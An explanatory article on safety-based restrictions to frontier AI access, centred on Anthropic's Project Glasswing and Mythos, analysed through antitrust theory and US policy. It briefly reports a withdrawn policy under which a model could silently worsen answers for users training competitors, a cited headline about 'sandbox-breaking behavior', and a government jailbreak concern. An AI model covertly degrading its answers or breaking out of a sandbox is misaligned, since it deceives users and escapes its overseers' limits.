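# Safety restrictions on access to frontier AI: how to tell custodianship from protection of incumbents

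## What restricted access is, and why it is disputed

Restricted access means that only approved users may use an artificial intelligence (AI) model or some of its capabilities. Developers apply it mainly to frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time, citing danger as the reason. Governments have begun to set similar limits. The limits determine both who can misuse a model and which companies can build on it.

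Software security gives the clearest example. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan to give the model to selected organisations rather than release it generally. These were named partners, including Google, Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

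Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition and politics, examined which firms lacked access. Google could use the model to secure its browser, but companies that compete with Google's many products could not use it to secure theirs. CrowdStrike had access that smaller security firms lacked. Singh argues that once such a model reaches the public, firms that were denied early access will be less able to defend themselves against attackers than firms that had it, and customers may notice.

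A restriction is stewardship if it reduces a danger and is no broader or longer-lasting than the danger requires. It is gatekeeping if it protects whoever controls access, or their partners, from competition. The same restriction can be both. Telling stewardship from gatekeeping requires some knowledge of what developers restrict.

### The forms a restriction takes

In a staged release, the developer first releases a smaller version of a model or gives a small group access, then widens access after watching what happens. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text-generating model GPT-2.

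Other restrictions depend on who the user is. The developer chooses trusted partners, organisations that may use the model before the public or instead of it. It can pick them by hand or invite applications under published conditions. The difference matters a great deal to an excluded firm, because with published conditions it at least knows what it would take to get in. Anthropic began with a chosen group. In October 2026 it announced an expanded verification programme with three tiers of access, to which security teams may apply, and said the Glasswing members would move into one of them.

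A developer can also sell a weaker version of the model to the public. Anyone may use it, but classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers) restrict most users' access to its risky capabilities. Approved users face fewer blocks.

The last form, withholding a model's weights, is so common that people rarely think of it as a restriction. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can turn users away, record what they do and tighten the blocking rules later, but it loses these controls over any copy that is downloaded. Withholding weights treats all outsiders alike, but it most affects firms that would have hosted the model themselves or built a competing product from it.

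The justification for restricting access is dual use, meaning that the same capability serves protective and harmful ends. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The maintainers could use a description of the flaw to fix it, and have since patched it, but an attacker could use the same description against any machine that had not yet received the patch. The order in which people get the capability therefore matters. On its *Project Glasswing* overview page, Anthropic describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start".

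How much the restriction improves safety depends on marginal risk, the danger that wider access adds to what people can already do without it. If another company's model finds the same flaws, restricting this one protects few people. Anthropic itself expected such capabilities to spread before long, which is a good reason to help defenders act quickly, but also a reason to expect the case for excluding others to weaken, perhaps within months.

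### How a real danger can still produce an advantage

Economists worked out the mechanism decades before anyone applied it to AI. Antitrust writers had concentrated on predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until a smaller one gives up. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described a less expensive method, which is to raise the rival's costs. Even if the rival stays in the market, it sells less, and the large firm can immediately raise its price or take some of the business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.

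They also give a condition under which the strategy pays. Hold the large firm's output fixed. It gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost:

Δp > ΔAC, where Δp = k × ΔMC

Here Δp is the rise in price, ΔAC is the rise in the large firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the rise in what it costs the small rivals to supply one more unit. The fraction of ΔMC that ends up in the market price is k, which is larger when buyers have few alternatives.

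Suppose, for illustration, that a new security certificate costs a large software firm $1 per customer and its small rivals $5. If the rivals pass on half of their increase to customers, the market price rises by $2.50, and the large firm gains $1.50 per customer after paying for its own certificate. If they pass on only a tenth, the price rises by 50 cents and the large firm loses 50 cents per customer. These results are the same whether the certificate improves security a great deal or not at all.

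Krattenmaker and Salop applied the idea to supply contracts in *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986). They examined foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input or a route to customers so that those rivals compete less effectively. The starkest example is the aluminium producer Alcoa, which reportedly paid power companies to promise not to sell electricity to other aluminium makers. Alcoa bought no electricity from those companies, so it was paying only for the exclusion.

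*Exclusion and Antitrust*, Krattenmaker and Salop's shorter article for general readers, reduces the analysis to two steps. The first is to establish whether the conduct has raised competitors' costs significantly and in a way they cannot avoid. The second is to establish whether the excluding firms can now charge more than a competitive price. A complaint from an aluminium maker that could buy equally cheap power elsewhere would fail at the first step. If plenty of other aluminium makers still had power, a complaint would fail at the second, because Alcoa could not have raised its prices.

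A restricted model could play the role that electricity played in the Alcoa example. A small security firm without access may well have higher costs or a worse product if no other model can do the same work. The second step is harder to satisfy. Glasswing's launch partners include two large security companies and three large cloud companies, which compete with one another, so the project could hurt many outsiders and still leave customers with a choice. Glasswing also differs because Alcoa paid its suppliers to promise that they would refuse its rivals, while Anthropic announced no such promise to its partners.

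Wesley Liebeler objected that the two-step approach gives efficiency too little weight, just when courts had stopped treating injury to a competitor as injury to competition. Krattenmaker and Salop's best reply is that the harm usually comes from a single clause that requires the supplier to refuse rivals, so a court can often strike out that clause and keep whatever savings the rest of the contract brings. The same idea underlies the search for a less restrictive alternative, a measure that gives comparable safety while excluding fewer people or firms.

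Besides excluding others by contract, a firm can get a government to exclude them. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new firms. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

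Stigler's worked example is the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, and 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. A road does not wear out faster because it has a second station on it. Yet when Stigler compared limits across the states he found a mixed picture. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where rail hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. They also allowed heavier trucks where more of the roads had a good surface. Road damage was a real consideration, then, alongside the railways' interest, at least for four-wheel trucks. (For six-wheel trucks his own figures show a road-surface effect too weak to distinguish from chance.)

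His general claim goes further than this evidence. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. The economist Sam Peltzman prefers a milder version, in which a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). For example, proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it far more easily than a small innovator, but few people would conclude that drug companies should stop testing.

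In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explains why such rules find support outside the industry. When he reviewed proposed federal regulations, he expected businesses to welcome his efforts to get rid of costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would succeed. He uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a reason they can repeat in public. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also support the laws because they make money when their legal competitors are closed for the day.

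### Why motive does not settle the matter

Finding the bootlegger in Yandle's story is not enough to judge the law, because Sunday drinking may still do harm. If it does, the law may be a good one, with the bootleggers' profits as an unpleasant side effect. Similarly, large drug companies may favour strict testing because it keeps small rivals out, but patients still need the testing.

A company's sincerity doesn't prove much either. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he thinks many leaders of the frontier companies are serious people in a difficult position. But he objects that they are creating a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may do advanced work, and that "good intentions are not a governance system". His example is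 an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen the model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism. Konwinski objected less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make.

Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and AI shows one way in which it is crude. His theory gave two motives to two separate groups, but a single AI developer can both fear its own model and earn money from the partners it admits. Its staff may not know which motive decided a given restriction. Pretext, a stated reason that is not the real reason for a restriction, does occur, and an internal memo that exposes it is valuable evidence, but usually there is no such memo. Outsiders can still check how much danger a restriction removes, whom it shuts out, for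 how long, and whether something narrower would have worked.

### What competition law forbids

American courts also look mostly at conduct and effects. The main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Section 2 outlaws monopolisation and attempts at it, which a single firm can commit. Read literally, section 1 would forbid almost any business arrangement, so the Supreme Court long ago confined the Act to unreasonable restraints. The FTC gives the example of two people forming a partnership, which restrains trade in a sense but may not do so unreasonably.

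Courts judge reasonableness in two ways. They treat some agreements, such as those among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids, as illegal "per se" and hear no justification for them. For most others they use the rule of reason, which FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws* describes as weighing the harm to competition against the business justifications and any benefits to competition. A company that restricts access because of a danger needs the rule of reason, because under the per se rule it could not argue that its restriction had a good purpose.

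The doubtful category is the concerted refusal to deal, or group boycott, in which firms agree not to supply another firm or to exclude it. In *Klor's* (1959), a small appliance shop complained that manufacturers had conspired with a larger competitor to cut it off, and the Supreme Court treated such agreements with particular suspicion. The Court was more cautious in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). It refused to apply the per se rule to a purchasing cooperative that had expelled a member, because the member had not shown that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition. Krattenmaker and Salop thought the Court might have meant to require this showing only in cases about purchasing cooperatives.

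Singh argues that Glasswing could be a concerted refusal to deal, and so could be illegal per se. That seems to go further than the published facts support. Anthropic says that it grants access, and it doesn't mention any power for the partners to keep others out. If the partners had that power, her argument would be much stronger, and a court would then have to decide whether the model was essential to competing in security software.

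European Union law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits agreements between firms whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its third paragraph, which AZTN's *Common Rules on Competition, Taxation and Approximation of Laws* (2023) reproduces, allows an exemption on four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction in the agreement must be indispensable, and the firms must not be able to use the agreement to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

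Article 102 forbids one or more firms in a dominant position from abusing it. The official text lists examples of abuse, which include limiting technical development in ways that harm consumers, and treating equivalent trading partners differently so that some are at a competitive disadvantage (EUR-Lex, 2016). An AI developer that gives access to one security firm and refuses a similar one might fall under the second example, but only if the developer is dominant, which can't be assumed.

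None of these provisions mentions safety, so a developer or partner who cites danger as a justification has to argue in terms of reasonableness, progress or indispensability. A court then has to judge that argument before all the facts are known.

### What finished cases add

When a firm restricts access to a model, the danger it cites is still a forecast. The firm usually has the best information about that danger, but it also has a stake in whether others believe the forecast. The firms it excludes have a stake too, and they know much less. An outsider deciding at that point whether to believe the warning has little to go on besides reputation.

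Older cases help with some of this difficulty. Telephone companies, drug makers and chip designers have cited danger when they kept competitors out or gave information to a few firms first. In many of those cases, people later learned what happened when access widened, whether a narrower rule was enough, and whether the restriction ended when the danger did. We can use those facts to ask which signs, visible at the time, accompanied justified restrictions and which accompanied exclusionary ones.

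Past restrictions are difficult to use as evidence. If a feared harm never occurred, it may have been imaginary, or the restriction may have prevented it. We can tell which only from cases where access opened while the hazard remained. The record also overrepresents disputed restrictions, because excluded competitors sue over restrictions they think unjustified and courts write long opinions about them, while a sensible precaution that expired on time tends to leave hardly any documents.

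## Project Glasswing: a laboratory chooses who gets its strongest model

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, after many of its partners had already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks. The outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, a large security company. The announcement did not name the 40-odd other organisations.

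Partners could use the model to search for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. They could also use it for penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Open-source foundations received $4 million in cash. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days, and suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work.

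### Who could hear about the flaws

The partners were to share what they learned with one another, as far as they could. But in a letter he released on 18 May, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained that Anthropic had made participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from warning other organisations about critical flaws. He thought a large hospital with access should be able to tell smaller hospitals running similar software what the model had found. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), from Rep. Gottheimer's office, presents the change that followed as a response to his letter.

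In the Reuters report *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson denied that there had ever been a non-disclosure agreement specific to Glasswing. The spokesperson said Anthropic had written confidentiality into the partners' contracts at their request, because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. Anthropic had begun telling partners about looser terms the week before. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* dates the change to the day Gottheimer released his letter, so it's hard to know how much the letter influenced it.

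Under the new terms, partners may share what they learn with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, provided they follow responsible disclosure norms. The original terms therefore seem to have restricted more than safety required. A bank has good reason to hide an unrepaired hole in its own network, but much less reason to keep trusted security teams from learning about a hole in software that other banks also run. Anthropic fixed the terms within weeks, which suggests that narrower restrictions would have been workable from the start.

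### From a chosen group to an application form

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many came from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says it chose partners because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

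That is a sensible way to rank targets by the harm an attack would do, but it is also close to a measure of size. A young company with few customers will fail the test almost by definition, however carefully it would look after the model. The main exception is code that many others build on. One example is wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library used by billions of devices, in which Mythos Preview found a serious flaw.

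Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* cites a Financial Times report that they included Samsung, the New York Stock Exchange, NATO and Okta, which sells login software. A company that competed with an unreported member could not learn from Anthropic that its competitor had access to the model.

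A week later Anthropic split the model into two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that they share the same base model. Fable went on general release with conservative safeguards, while Mythos went only to selected partners, without those restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity. When a Fable user made a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answered instead. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dianne Penn warned this would also catch some legitimate security work. Both models became unavailable for a time after a United States export directive in June.

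Anthropic next widened access to the model's results, before widening access to the model itself. From 21 August, Enterprise customers could use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan code they owned. They received a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they couldn't give the model instructions and so couldn't ask it for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly.

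This is a good example of a less restrictive alternative, and it arrived four and a half months after the launch. It might have been possible sooner, since Claude Security had been running on Anthropic's public models since about the beginning of May. Anthropic says it was still developing the safeguards, but outsiders can't easily check that explanation.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its three-tier Cyber Verification Program. The table lists the rules as of early December 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

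| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None; the US government takes part in each review |

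All three tiers include the Mythos models. This is much better for small security companies, which in April could only lobby Anthropic for access. A small testing firm can now see that it needs, for example, a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and either a recent piece of client work or a recent credit for discovering a published flaw.

Early partners still have some advantages. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest blocks, and did not need new approval for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). New applicants have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they can't do in the tier below.

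The rules on client work may matter more. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for its customers must apply again for each service or product, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can instruct the model themselves. The safety reason is clear enough, since such a product would give the capability to people nobody has vetted. But security firms depend on selling to customers, and Anthropic had been working with existing partners since August to build Mythos into their products. Anthropic alone can also decide to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

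Anthropic does not charge extra for the less restricted version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists it at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the April prices, and *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same price for the general version. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If both claims are right, most of the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.1 blocked did not need blocking.

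OpenAI has a similar arrangement, but it was already taking applications while Anthropic was still choosing the users of Mythos by hand. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme vets researchers and organisations. By June, according to Axios, it was giving those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for finding bugs and studying malware. Individuals could also join, including the blogger George Liu, who calls Anthropic's later programme similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. In his letter, Gottheimer urged OpenAI to let participants share serious findings, although he did not claim that it had stopped them.

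### How dangerous the model was

Anthropic's clearest comparison concerns turning software flaws into working attacks, which is a separate skill from finding them. Its earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. When Anthropic asked the model to turn them into working attacks, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already repaired these flaws. Browsers also run web code inside a sandbox, a walled-off area that limits the damage an attack can do. In another case, Mythos Preview got out of the sandbox by chaining four flaws together.

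Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes these results. An independent software developer, he knows that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, so he checked OpenBSD's public records. He found a repair from March 2026 that matched Anthropic's description of the 27-year-old flaw, and the surrounding code was indeed that old. He also noted that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were reporting a sudden rise in good AI-written bug reports. He concluded that giving trusted teams extra time justified leaving people like him without access.

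Mythos Preview has also had some outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulations of attacks that take many steps. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. That is good evidence that the model can carry out a long attack, though success in a simulation doesn't show how often it would succeed against a company that was fighting back. Mythos Preview also came first on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two new academic tests of attack-writing whose development Anthropic supported.

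In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the launch a fantastic publicity move and flatly denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. His short post gives no comparison. He may still be partly right, because Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but it claims that Mythos finds subtler ones and is better at exploiting them. If so, much of the added risk from wider access to Mythos came from its ability to write attacks, and access to a tool that only found and repaired flaws would have added much less risk.

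Later figures give a rough idea of how much the restricted model adds. According to Help Net Security, an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model it tested. At least one other model had therefore found each of the rest. Anthropic also tests its models on 1,829 flaws that are already public. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%, and Opus 5.5, which is on general release, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. By the autumn, then, ordinary customers were using a model that matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on this test, but they did not have permission to use all of its abilities.

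### How many flaws anyone repaired

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. Partners reported finding more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Anthropic did not publish the total number fixed, but some partners reported progress. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, and a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

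Anthropic gave much better figures for open-source software, where it scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. Coopersmith (2026) copied the public totals for all severities to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The other numbers come from Anthropic's May update.

| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
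| The model's own estimate of what it had found | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Repairs that Anthropic knew of | 97 | 75 |

The model's estimates were reasonably good. Human reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws it had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were in fact high or critical. If that second rate holds for the rest, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

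Maintainers had fixed only about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, and they had not yet been told about most of the flaws. This was still progress since the day of the launch, when more than 99% of Anthropic's discoveries were unrepaired, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Rep. Latta's office.

Anthropic offers several explanations. Many reports were recent, and the usual convention allows 90 days before publication. Some maintainers fix things without announcing it. But many maintainers were also overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked for the reports immediately, without a human check, so 1,129 went out unvetted. Glasswing largely gave maintainers more work. The donations and a later $35 million fund helped, but the fund provides credits for using Claude, not cash.

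Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks the public to trust it. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, because they would help attackers. That does not explain why the total number of partners' repairs is missing, since that number would not help attackers. The October figures reported by Help Net Security also omit it. According to those figures, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scanning found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Garrity (2026), who followed the project for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic did not update its public ledger of disclosures from May until about the beginning of September.

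Slow repairs are a reason to keep a dangerous model restricted for longer, since the vulnerabilities are still open. But they don't justify every exclusion. More companies scanning the same open-source projects would mostly have added to the backlog of the overworked volunteers who maintain them. A company scanning its own code can fix what it finds. Claude Security's customers did this with a weaker public model, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Excluding such companies from Mythos did not reduce the volunteers' workload.

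### Singh's antitrust argument

Madhavi Singh's case against Glasswing starts from the premise that the partners are acting together, which brings them under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The Department of Justice holds that exchanging information can break the law even without price fixing, and Singh points out that some of the world's most powerful companies were exchanging technical data and best practices in private. She fears that this could align their market behaviour and harm everyone outside the group.

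That depends on what the partners discuss. A competitor could learn very little about next year's prices from a list of security flaws in an operating system, but might learn a lot from a conversation about product plans. The uses Anthropic describes are of the first kind. The May change also somewhat weakens the complaint that outsiders can't get the information, since partners may share their findings but don't have to.

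Singh's next step, alleging a group boycott, requires an agreement to keep others out, like the one alleged in *Klor's*. Anthropic has a contract with each partner, but choosing its own customers does not make a supplier part of a conspiracy among them. Singh would need more evidence, such as a message in which one security company asked Anthropic to keep another out.

Two facts come a little closer to this. The partners asked for the confidentiality terms, so they influenced what outsiders could learn. Anthropic has also said that the June expansion followed several weeks of "close collaboration" with partners, among others, so the partners may have had some say in who joined. However, membership quadrupled in that expansion, whereas a boycott usually keeps others out.

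Singh's prediction that rivals would be less secure once the model reached the public doesn't depend on a conspiracy. Anthropic released the model to the public in June as Fable, with risky cybersecurity work blocked, so attackers did not get the same tool that partners had been using. But other developers still posed a danger. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many of them to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A company that had to wait until late August for a Mythos scan, or until October to apply for direct access, had lost much of its time to prepare.

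The partners' repairs also protect people outside the group, but how much depends on what they repair. When a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who uses Linux benefits, including the partner's competitors. When Google repairs its own browser, that protects the browser's users but not users of a rival browser built on different code. Some benefits stay entirely with the partner, as when Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

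Singh also complains that nobody explained the criteria for admission. She notes that Google was included but OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not. This was a fair criticism in April. The June statement about 100 million people answers part of it but doesn't explain why Anthropic began with two particular security companies. The selection is even harder to judge because the membership is unpublished. In May, for example, Anthropic reported that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, but didn't make clear whether Oracle had joined or was using another model.

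Singh's proposed remedy, a business review by the Department of Justice, is more persuasive than her claim that the project may be illegal. Companies can describe a planned collaboration to the department and ask for a letter stating whether it intends to challenge the plan, though the letter doesn't rule out a later case. The department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic to medical suppliers working together on protective equipment. A review of Glasswing could have examined how long the exclusivity would last and whether security justified its breadth. Singh would also have the department check that partners used the model to secure their systems and not to improve what they sell. Anthropic went beyond that limit in August, when it began putting Mythos into partners' products. This may well make the hospitals and utilities that buy those products safer, but it also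 made access to the model a selling point.

### What exclusion cost

Damage to an excluded company would appear as lost customers, more break-ins or a lower share price. Anthropic's public results count only flaws and repairs, so they can't show any of this. Share prices would be hard to interpret because investors learned two things from the April announcement: who had access, and that AI could now do much of what security companies charge for. A fall in an excluded company's shares might reflect either. Comparing its share price with those of CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, which received the same bad news but also got access, would help to separate the two. The June expansion is less useful because investors did not have a full list of the new members.

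Anthropic measured what each level of access allows by giving Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage cyberattack challenges, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security reports the results. With the safeguards that ordinary customers face, the system blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, it blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, it blocked none, and the model completed 34.

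For a firm that sells penetration testing, that determines whether it has a tool at all. A company that only wants to repair its own software loses much less, because the public models will search its code for flaws, and since August Enterprise customers have been able to have Mythos do it. By December 2026, the restriction most affected security firms that were still waiting for Red Team Access or wanted to sell a product whose customers could instruct the model themselves.

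## The United States government's trusted partners

In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview. By July the United States government had a part in such decisions and, according to some accounts, the final say. The government sells no cloud services or security software, so the most obvious reason to distrust a company that picks its own users doesn't apply to it. But the government has published much less about how it chooses than Anthropic eventually did.

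### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An executive order instructs federal agencies and is not an act of Congress. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a test for AI models and a procedure for developers whose models reach the test's threshold.

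The test is a classified benchmark of a model's cyberattack and defence capabilities. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director at the White House. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

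The procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access. The order does not limit how long the partners may then have the model before everyone else, which is the period that matters most to an excluded competitor.

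The order also does not specify what a firm must do to qualify. But a separate passage suggests whom the government wanted to help. It directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic would have passed over most of these, because it looked for partners whose failure could affect 100 million people.

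Another clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This only stops officials from claiming a licensing power under that section, because the order expressly preserves any powers that agencies hold under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that failed to become a trusted partner could not sue under it.

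### Eighteen days in June

Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one of those other powers to direct Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the directive and notes that Fable had been on the market for three days.

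Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) says that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing for the government's records on AI access, also says that nobody had used export-control authority for a comparable purpose before. The rule concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including its American customers.

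The government's concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Five senators wrote to the administration in August that the department had not disclosed its concern at the time and that later accounts described a "narrow jailbreak finding" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. He told reporters that he found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, Fable added little risk and the directive protected very few people. The department may have had evidence he hadn't seen, but outsiders can't check.

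*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed unavailable. Restoring the more dangerous model first can make sense, because a jailbreak matters most when anyone can try it, and a small group of vetted users is easier to watch. As a side effect, approved organisations had Mythos 5 while their competitors had neither model.

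OpenAI announced on the same day that only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was acting on a request, not an order, and was openly unhappy about it. It said the model did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold, although it accepted that there might be risks it had not foreseen, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI lost sales, while any competitive advantage went to the approved customers. Because nobody published their names, a company could not tell whether its rivals were among them.

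The Commerce Department lifted the remaining export controls on 30 June. The government's first head start was therefore short, at least for Anthropic's partners, who had Mythos 5 to themselves for about four days. But the government and Anthropic had settled the matter in private. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", but the next developer whose model is restricted can learn very little from that about what it would have to do to get the controls lifted.

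### Gold Eagle and the disputed approvals

The order had also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, and on 14 July the White House launched one called Gold Eagle. Its official job is to collect flaws that government and industry find, decide which are most urgent and coordinate repairs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). It does not order companies to fix anything. The administration did not say which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect the sensitive information it collected.

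This was needed because Glasswing had overwhelmed volunteer maintainers with reports. A body that can see everyone's findings could stop five companies from scanning the same project and reporting the same bug. No single developer could easily do that for its competitors.

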